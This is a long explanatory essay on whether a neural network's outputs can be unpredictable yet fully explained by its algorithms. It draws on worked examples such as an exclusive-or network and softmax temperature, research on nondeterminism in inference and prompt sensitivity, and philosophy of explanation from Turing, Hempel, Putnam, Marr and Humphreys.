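# Can a neural network's outputs be unpredictable and still be fully explained by its algorithms?

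## How a trained network produces an output, and why its makers can be surprised

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many small computing units, and what it does depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights, or trillions in the largest. Anyone who has the weights can write down every addition and multiplication between a question and the model's answer. Yet the models' answers and abilities keep surprising the people who built them. Whether an output can be both unpredictable and fully explained depends on what one means by predicting and explaining it.

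### One forward pass, by hand

A single unit does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, write the total as

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the unit's output as f(z). A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: f(z) = max(0, z). The kink at zero looks trivial, but a network needs something like it. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still only weighted sums, so without the kink a hundred layers could do no more than one.

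In a feedforward network, the simplest design, units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. The computer calculates the first layer's outputs from the network's input, uses them to calculate the second layer's outputs, and continues through the last layer. This run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Exclusive-or makes a good example because it is tiny and still needs more than one unit. The function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit with a cut-off amounts to a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this limit in 1969. Two intermediate or "hidden" units remove it. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin print,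 both hidden units add the two inputs with weights of 1. The first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1, and the output takes the first and subtracts twice the second:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Take the last row. The inputs add up to 2, so h₁ is 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 1, so h₂ is 1. The output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is right. In the first row the second unit's total is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. (The output unit applies a ReLU as well, which changes none of these values.)

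The table gives every step for every possible input. A shorter description is also correct. h₁ counts how many inputs are on, h₂ comes on only when both are, and the output uses h₂ to cancel the count in that case. This description explains what the numbers in the table are for, and someone could have the whole table without ever working that out. With nine weights and biases, working it out from the table takes about a minute.

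### Where the weights come from

The textbook stipulates those nine numbers. In practice, a training algorithm finds the weights, and it is usually some form of gradient descent. The algorithm measures how wrong the output is, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the weight of −2 in the example had started at −1. The network would then answer 1 for the input (1,1) instead of 0. If the error is the square of the difference, it equals 1, and its rate of change with respect to this weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h₂ = 2. With a step size of 0.25, the weight moves from −1 to −1.5 and the answer falls from 1 to 0.5. The next step brings the weight to −1.75 and the answer to 0.25. If the other weights stay fixed, the error keeps falling and the weight approaches −2. The other three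 inputs don't affect this weight, because h₂ is zero for all of them. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, using backpropagation, which passes the error back through the layers, but each adjustment is of this kind. No one tells the network that h₂ should detect the case where both inputs are on.

A language model applies the same procedure to text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one forward pass turns the text so far into a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The computer then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the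 next run might give "the" a probability of 0.77. Producing a long answer means repeating this loop thousands of times, with the weights fixed throughout.

In pretraining, which makes up most of the training, the model predicts the next token in existing text. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the error is about 0.82; if the model gave it only 0.08, the error is about 2.5. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Later stages of training adjust the same weights using examples of instructions with good responses, people's preferences between responses, and problems with checkable answers.

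A language model differs from the exclusive-or network mostly in size. The transformer, the design behind current models, also has operations that let different positions in a text affect one another, but those are fixed arithmetic too. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and biases and learned from over 15 trillion tokens. A forward pass uses each weight roughly once per token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly thirteen thousand years to work out the probabilities for a single next token, and would then have a table like the one above but no short explanation of it.

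### Three algorithms, two of them known

The claim that a network's low-level algorithms explain its outputs is ambiguous, because a trained network involves at least three things that can properly be called algorithms.

Engineers write the *training algorithm*, which sets the weights, and they know exactly what it is. According to *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, a 2023 article in Scientific American, the code for a language model fills only a few screens. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it gets its results.

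The *inference algorithm* is the fixed arithmetic that turns an input into an output once training has stopped. It is the loop described above with all the numbers filled in. This algorithm too is known exactly, at least to whoever has the weights, which is anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama, or the company in the case of a closed model.

The *learned algorithm* is the procedure that the weights carry out. In the exclusive-or network, it is "count the inputs that are on, and cancel if there are two". It consists of the same multiplications as the inference algorithm, described in terms of their purpose. When training has found the weights, nobody has written this procedure down, so somebody has to discover it, for instance by looking for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that together produce one behaviour.

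A programmer could know every line of a language model's code and every one of its weights without knowing what procedures it learned in training. Language models can, for instance, pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, although their weights do not change while they run. This "in-context learning" surprised researchers, since learning was supposed to end with training. In 2022, as Scientific American recounts, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues at Google Research and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich showed that it can follow the same basic procedure as gradient descent. Engineers had written gradient descent into the training algorithm but not into the inference algorithm, and the models acquired a version of it through training.

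How well researchers understand a network depends on which algorithm is meant. They understand the training and inference algorithms almost fully, but they often understand little about the learned algorithms inside a large model.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The puzzle is older than neural networks. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Lovelace held that the engine could not come up with ideas of its own: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers turned this into the stronger claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) points out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence lacks the word "only". Lovelace also made plain in the notes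 that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, because people could know which operations it should perform without knowing the result.

Turing considered a version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he calculated what they would do in a hurried, slipshod way. He would assume that one voltage was the same as another, then forget the assumption before the experiment was over. This proves little on its own, since a critic can reply that a more careful person would have seen the result coming. Turing expected a different complaint, that the surprise reflects some creative act in the observer and does the machine no credit. He answered that finding a person or a book surprising takes just as much of a creative act.

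Turing's better argument that machines can surprise us applies to careful people as well. He thought the opposite belief rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone has to work those consequences out, which can take a long time. A person who knows a network's rules and all its weights knows something whose consequences include every answer the network will ever give, but has worked out almost none of those answers.

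This shows that we can know a machine's rules without knowing what will happen when it runs. It does not show that machines originate anything, which was Lovelace's topic. It also leaves open how much work it takes to derive the consequences of the rules, and whether there is a quicker way to do so than running the machine.

Later in the same paper, Turing proposed something closer to present-day networks, a simple "child machine" that would be taught. He noticed an apparent paradox, because learning seems to change the machine's rules, yet fixed rules completely describe how it reacts. He answered that the fixed rules stay the same, while learning changes rules of a "less pretentious kind". This is close to the distinction between an inference algorithm and a learned one, though he wrote decades before large networks existed. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite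 what is going on inside", but still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. So someone can predict behaviour without understanding the mechanism, just as a dog's owner can predict much of what it will do without knowing about neurons. It is harder to say whether someone can understand the mechanism without being able to predict the behaviour.

### The question

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it ran to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that experts on the checking software certified it the next day. Claude produced its part through forward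 passes, which consist entirely of a known kind of arithmetic, yet nobody could have written the proof down beforehand. Only a month earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

Daria Kim, a legal scholar, argues in Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024) that a network's outputs are hard to predict partly because computing them takes so many steps, even though the network's numbers and rules fully determine them. On this view, "black box" refers to our limited insight into what the numbers mean and doesn't imply any mysterious power. That seems right but incomplete. Long division is also fully determined, and people still have to do it to get the answer. Philosophers use the term "weak emergence" for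 properties that follow from the parts in this way but can be derived only by going through every step.

But showing that a network's weights determine its output explains little. The table for exclusive-or determines all four outputs, yet a reader could check every entry without seeing why the network works. If "explained" means only that the output follows from the weights, then every output of every network is already explained, including those that baffle everyone, and an output can trivially be both unpredictable and explained. A stronger meaning is that someone has found the learned algorithm and can say how it produces the output. One might then expect that person to be able to predict the output, and a remaining surprise would suggest that the explanation was incomplete.

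The question concerns a person who knows a network's weights, its rules of arithmetic, the input, and any random numbers used to pick tokens. Can an output, or an ability that shows up across many outputs, be impossible for this person to predict without running the network and still be completely explained by the network's algorithms?

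## Four ways an output can be unpredictable

People who call a neural network unpredictable may mean any of four things. The software may pick tokens at random. Rounding errors may differ between runs. The output may already be determined, but nobody has worked it out. Or the network may develop an ability that nobody expected before training. These cases differ in what is unknown and to whom. Random draws and rounding errors are compatible with the idea that a network's algorithms explain what it does. The harder questions are whether anyone can know a determined output without running the network, and what explains an ability that nobody foresaw.

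### Random draws

A language model's forward pass first produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes every score positive by taking its exponential and then divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponentials come in:

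| Token | Score | exp(z/1) | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/0.5) | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature, T, makes the highest-scoring token more likely. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" is shorthand for always choosing it, which engineers call greedy decoding.

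At higher temperatures the software draws a number between 0 and 1. In the example at T = 1, a draw below 0.665 gives A, one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives B, and anything higher gives C. A draw of 0.7 therefore picks B at T = 1 but A at T = 0.5. The number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a sequence that looks random from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who has the seed can work out the draw, but the user doesn't know it, so to the user the token is a matter of chance.

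The weights set the odds of each answer and the seed determines which one is drawn, but the odds may be so lopsided that someone without the seed can often guess the answer. *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a 2026 page of measurements on one open-weight model, reports the model's one-word answers at a temperature of 1. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 22 of 24 cases. Its coin flips came up heads 88% of the time. Its favourite colour was harder to guess, since the most common answer, crimson, came up in only 8 of 29 cases.

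Users can't always switch the randomness off. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user sets. This doesn't affect whether the output has an explanation. Even if a company replaced the random number generator with physical noise that nobody could compute in advance, the unpredictability would come from the noise source, not the network.

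### Rounding and batching

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, using the same prompt, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

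The differences begin with rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, and they round after an addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. BF16 can hold 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. Take the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

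- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1: the first two make 0.0043. The total of 1.0043 is just past the halfway point, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the first two make 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result. But finer steps don't always eliminate the effect of order. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different totals.

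The order of the additions can change between two identical requests because a server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although none of the other users' text leaks into it. Thinking Machines Lab argued that a common explanation misses this cause. According to that explanation, which the lab illustrated with a passage from Yuan and colleagues, a graphics chip divides a sum among many cores and adds the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. But a chip gave exactly the same bits when it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, and a typical forward pass contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first.

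The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because they removed the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

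A difference in the last digit matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word on each set-up. The two texts then differ, so every later forward pass starts from a different input.

Yuan and colleagues also measured what this does to test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The set has only 30 problems, so getting one more right or wrong moves the score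 by more than three points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only about one point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere across the set-ups (2.2% did in FP32). A model's score can therefore be fairly steady even when its wording varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments with larger swings, in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

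Here the user lacks only a record of how the server grouped and divided the work, which the operator could keep. The inference algorithm accounts for the answer if we count the rounding and the order of the additions as part of it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) discusses temperature and rounding as sources of apparent indeterminism, and notes that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. Someone with the weights, the input, the random numbers and the exact order of the additions can derive the answer down to the last token, so neither random draws nor rounding makes an output harder to explain.

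### Fixed in advance but not yet known

Once Thinking Machines Lab had removed the variation, the answer to the Feynman prompt was determined before anyone ran the model. But until someone runs the model, nobody knows the answer, not even a person who has the weights. The inference algorithm fully explains the answer. Whether it can be found with less computation than running the network is a separate question.

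A network's outputs on similar inputs can be a poor guide to its output on a new one, as experiments with small changes to prompts show. Testers often put a few solved examples before a question, and in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, so "?" was an unusually bad choice, but nothing about a question mark would have led anyone to expect that. A Llama model almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B scored better overall but was just as sensitive.

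Some of this sensitivity to prompts may come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares rigid scoring rules with scoring by another language model and finds much less sensitivity with the latter. A rigid rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it isn't phrased in the expected form. This is a good reason not to conclude that a question mark in the prompt made GPT-4o lose half its knowledge. The scoring method matters less for predicting outputs, because a change in phrasing is still a change in the output.

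*When Stability Fails* (2026) separates sensitivity to wording from chance variation. In its experiments, language models used the same biological data to produce a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models, repeating a prompt gave nearly the same list each time, but two similar prompts produced lists with very little overlap, so knowing one list was little help in guessing the other. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

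General knowledge about prompts is only partly useful for predicting outputs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in two model families, changes in the first half of a prompt had more effect on larger models, and changes in the second half had more effect on smaller ones. But Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a given phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example, so a tester who knows that a phrasing usually works well may still not know how it will affect the next question.

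Training is also a calculation with a predetermined result, the trained weights, if the engineers fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one network's accuracy was 41.27% and the other's was 30.85%.

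By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. But when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, pairs of networks that had started out almost identical disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, about the same as the 10.7% for pairs that had started from entirely different random weights. Someone could have forecast the accuracy to within a fraction of a point without knowing which images a particular network would get wrong. In networks without a hidden layer, the same tiny initial change altered no predictions.

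In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy, and trained both copies while holding all other sources of variation fixed. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably made the copies diverge. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. Havlík compares the sensitivity of neural networks with that of the weather, a chaotic system in which a tiny difference in starting conditions can grow into a different forecast. The comparison is loose, because Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, whereas in a standard chaotic system it would.

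In these experiments, the training algorithm accounts for the final weights, and the inference algorithm for what the network does with them. Sensitivity makes it risky to predict one run from a similar one, but the two algorithms still fully account for each run.

### Abilities nobody foresaw

An ability is a pattern across many outputs, such as translating between two languages or adding long numbers. An ability is unforeseen if nobody expected it before training. At that point nobody knows which procedures gradient descent will find, including the engineers who wrote the training algorithm.

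In-context learning is a clear example of an ability that researchers didn't foresee. People can also foresee an ability but be wrong about when it will appear. Much of the debate about unforeseen abilities concerns ones that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, where both the kind of ability and its timing are in question.

Havlík argues that it is practically impossible to predict which abilities will appear as networks grow, even though each unit does only simple arithmetic. He also concludes that these abilities are emergent and don't reduce to the behaviour of the individual units. The second claim needs more support than the first, because failing to predict an ability doesn't show that the units can't account for it. The calculation may be too long, or people may never have thought to look for the ability.

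The training algorithm explains the weights, and the inference algorithm explains every output that displays the ability. Neither describes the learned algorithm, which is what the network is carrying out when it displays the ability. This makes an unforeseen ability harder to find than a single unknown output. Running the network once is enough to find an output, but finding an ability also requires someone to think of the right prompts and notice what the answers have in common. A person could have all the weights, run the network on a million prompts, and still miss an ability because none of the prompts called for it.

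## What it takes for an algorithm to explain an output

People expect different things of an explanation. Some are satisfied if a network's output follows from the weights and the rules. Others want to know which parts of the network produced it, or want to be able to judge from the explanation what the network would do in other cases. Philosophers of science have argued about such standards since the 1940s, and much of the argument has been about prediction.

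### Explaining by deriving

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins by explaining why the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly before it rises when the thermometer is put in hot water. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury, which sinks. Then the mercury warms up and rises, because it expands much more than glass. This explanation combines general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat with particular conditions, such as the thermometer being made of glass and the water being hot. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws and conditions together.

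Hempel and Oppenheim turned this pattern into a definition, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological model (*nomos* is Greek for law). On this model, an explanation is a deduction whose conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true and testable by observation, and they must include at least one general law that the deduction needs.

A forward pass fits the deductive model of explanation well. For the exclusive-or network with the input (1,1), the particular conditions are the two inputs and the nine weights and biases. The general rule is that each unit adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then applies the ReLU to the sum. Together these imply that the output is 0. A rule that engineers wrote may not count as a law, but it serves the same purpose in the deduction. The explanation must also be testable, and the testable claim is that a particular computer carries out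 the arithmetic, since no observation could refute the arithmetic itself. Once the premises include the rounding and the order of the additions, every output of every network has an explanation by this standard.

Hempel and Oppenheim also held that the same deduction explains an event if it is given afterwards and predicts the event if it is given beforehand. So they thought an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises, "if taken account of in time", could have been used to predict the event. This became known as the symmetry of explanation and prediction. If this symmetry holds, an output apparently cannot be both fully explained and unpredictable.

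The contradiction goes away once we separate having the premises from drawing the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement concerns which facts a person has and ignores the work of deduction. Turing warned against the fallacy of assuming that this work takes no time. Someone who has a large language model's weights and a prompt already has all the premises for predicting the next token, but could never finish the deduction by hand. A computer can finish it in a fraction of a second, but it does so by running the network. Philosophers use the term "weak emergence" for this kind of situation. The output is logically predictable, even though nobody may be able to predict it in practice.

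### Explained afterwards but not predicted

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon recounts that the symmetry claim met little published criticism for ten years, until the philosopher Michael Scriven began to attack it. Scriven argued that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve. He also gave the example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop it. A doctor who knew only that a patient had untreated syphilis should therefore have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

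Similarly, engineers can sometimes explain an accident in a way that would not have let them predict it. Suppose a bridge collapses, and engineers find signs of metal fatigue and rule out an excessive load and outside damage. They can conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. But if the only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell, they could not have used this explanation to predict the collapse.

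Hempel and Oppenheim had already discussed a car that overturns because a tyre bursts at high speed. They agreed that nobody could have predicted the crash from this information alone, and concluded that the explanation was incomplete. Hempel later answered Scriven in the same way. He argued that syphilis alone cannot explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains why someone won the lottery, and that anyone who had known beforehand how severe the bridge's fatigue was could have predicted its collapse.

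Part of this dispute is about how much an explanation has to include. Salmon points out that if an explanation must be a complete deduction, no example could show that an explanation fails to predict, because the claim that explanations predict then means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Salmon thinks the paresis case does count against a broader version of the claim, which also covers statistical explanations. Scientists who study the past seem to work more as Scriven described. According to Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, they often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions.

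The reverse claim, that every scientific prediction could also serve as an explanation, is harder to defend. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets people predict a storm but does not explain it, since a change in the atmosphere causes both. Salmon notes that sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were related. Similarly, someone who knows that Qwen3 often answers 42 when asked for a random number can make a good guess about its next answer without knowing why it produces that number so often.

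One half of the symmetry claim holds for networks, because a complete explanation of an output must imply that output. An account that is also compatible with a different output is missing something. But an incomplete explanation can still be correct and informative. Suppose researchers switch off a group of units in a language model, and it stops translating into French but otherwise works as before. They have learned that translation depends on those units, much as paresis depends on syphilis. They may still be unable to predict which prompts will make the model translate, or how well it will translate.

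### The square peg and the round hole

A deduction can also fail to explain for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In an example Salmon discusses, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. The result follows logically from the fact of the spell and the true generalisation that all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. This deduction fits Hempel and Oppenheim's model, but it doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because salt without a spell dissolves just as well.

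The derivation of a network's output can contain many facts that make no difference to that output. When the exclusive-or network receives the input (0,1), its second hidden unit gives 0, so the weight of −2 on that unit has no effect. A weight of −5 or 300 would have given the same answer. The derivation still includes this weight, and nothing in it shows that the weight is irrelevant.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument in a 1975 essay, *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*. His example was a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across, and a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could describe every atom in the peg and the board, calculate every path the peg might take, and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Or one could say that both are rigid and that the peg,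 at about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for the round hole. Putnam thought the calculation was either a terrible explanation or none at all, because it obscures the relevant facts. The short explanation also works for wood, steel or any other rigid material, whereas the calculation would have to be redone for each new set of atoms.

In the exclusive-or network, we can double both weights going into the first hidden unit and halve the weight coming out of it without changing the output for any input. The numbers in between change, so the old derivation no longer applies, but the description "count the inputs that are on, and cancel if there are two" applies to both networks.

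One reply is that the calculation does explain why the peg won't go through, although it is not the best explanation for most purposes. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued along these lines in 1999, saying that some people may have good reasons to be interested in the small-scale details. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a model chose "know" on one hardware set-up and "have" on another. A general account of how the model chooses verbs would apply equally to both set-ups, so explaining the difference requires the small-scale details.

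The reply seems right, and it means that the best level of explanation depends on the question. But Putnam's main point still holds, because someone could complete the whole calculation without noticing that the peg is too wide. Putnam's example is also easy, because pegs have familiar properties such as width and rigidity. For a network with billions of weights, nobody knows in advance which high-level properties to look for, or whether any would explain its outputs.

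### Knowing every weight without understanding the network

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what procedure it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In one of Marr's examples, a cash register adds up prices, may do so by adding the last digits first and carrying, and may be made of metal wheels or electronic circuits.

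People still fail to predict many of language models' abilities from the training objective, the training data and the design, even though engineers already seem able to describe these models at all three levels. Keller and Eisenmann point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that the hardware is well understood, that the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and that the developers chose the training objective.

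Engineers know a language model's training objective and its inference algorithm, but these are not quite what Marr meant by the computational and algorithmic levels. When a model completes "248 + 375 =", the problem at the computational level is addition, while the training objective specifies only predicting the next token. The inference algorithm consists of matrix multiplications, but an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level would describe the algorithm the model learned, such as a procedure for carrying digits.

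In their 2019 paper *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that produces them than through the resulting weights, and suggested that the same may be true of brains. The code helps explain how a network became able to recognise dogs, but it is less useful for explaining why the network labelled a particular cat as a dog, because the same code could have produced a network that got that picture right.

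The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemically opaque* for this kind of ignorance in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements relevant to knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all because of the kind of creature they are. Opacity therefore depends on both the process and the person, and it can change. A forward pass through the exclusive-or network stops being opaque after a minute's work. A forward pass through a large language model is too long for anyone to check, so as a whole it is essentially opaque to humans.

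Making every step available would not be enough to explain an output, because people may still not understand the steps. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Humphreys gives Egyptian inscriptions as an example of an opaque representation. Before the Rosetta Stone was discovered, people could see every sign in an inscription but not understand it. Sometimes a transformation makes such a representation readable. The raw data from a CT scanner mean nothing to most people until a mathematical operation turns them into a picture of the body. Humphreys writes that researchers did something similar for image-recognition networks by mapping the activity of inner layers back to pixels. They found that the first layer represented edges and the next represented combinations of edges.

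Humphreys left open whether such readable results partly reflect the transformation that produced them. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about language models in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that circuits and other simplified stand-ins for a model can contain concepts that researchers brought with them and that people then mistake for the model's own. The worry is reasonable, and experiments can address it. If a unit really detects edges and the network relies on it to recognise shapes, then switching it off should disrupt that recognition. Observing this disruption would be much stronger evidence than a picture that looks like an edge to a researcher.

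### What a person who understands can do

In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart (2025) asks whether scientists understand the weather by virtue of using a network to predict it. Beisbart draws on several theories of understanding to set out conditions for understanding. A person must have an explanation that is correct in its main respects and contains no irrelevant information. They must also accept the explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it.

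Weather networks already run into trouble with the explanation itself. Beisbart restates a network's forecast as an argument:

- At an earlier time, the temperature, pressure and so on had certain values.
- Their later values depend on the earlier ones as described by f, the function that the network computes.
- So they will have such and such values later.

Nobody can tell without studying the network closely whether f contains a law of physics, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation is known to contain laws of physics because its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

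If the aim is to understand the network instead of the weather, the second premise is certain, because f is by definition what the network computes. Correctness and justification are then no longer a problem. The full derivation still fails two of Beisbart's conditions, because it contains a great deal of irrelevant information and a person can hardly reason with it.

Beisbart describes what reasoning with an explanation involves by quoting a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. For instance, people who understand why something is so can put the explanation in their own words and work out what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different. If the bias of the exclusive-or network's second hidden unit is changed from −1 to −2, a person who knows what the unit is for can see that it will never come on, so nothing will cancel the count and the input (1,1) will give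 2. Someone who has only the table must calculate the row again. With a large language model, someone who has only the derivation would have to redo the entire calculation.

Henk de Regt, another philosopher Beisbart discusses, holds that a theory is intelligible to people if they can draw inferences from it without doing exact calculations. By this standard, explanation and prediction are connected, since someone who can anticipate nothing about a network's behaviour does not understand it. But the standard requires only rough inferences, such as which kinds of question will cause trouble, so a person can meet it without being able to predict any answer word for word.

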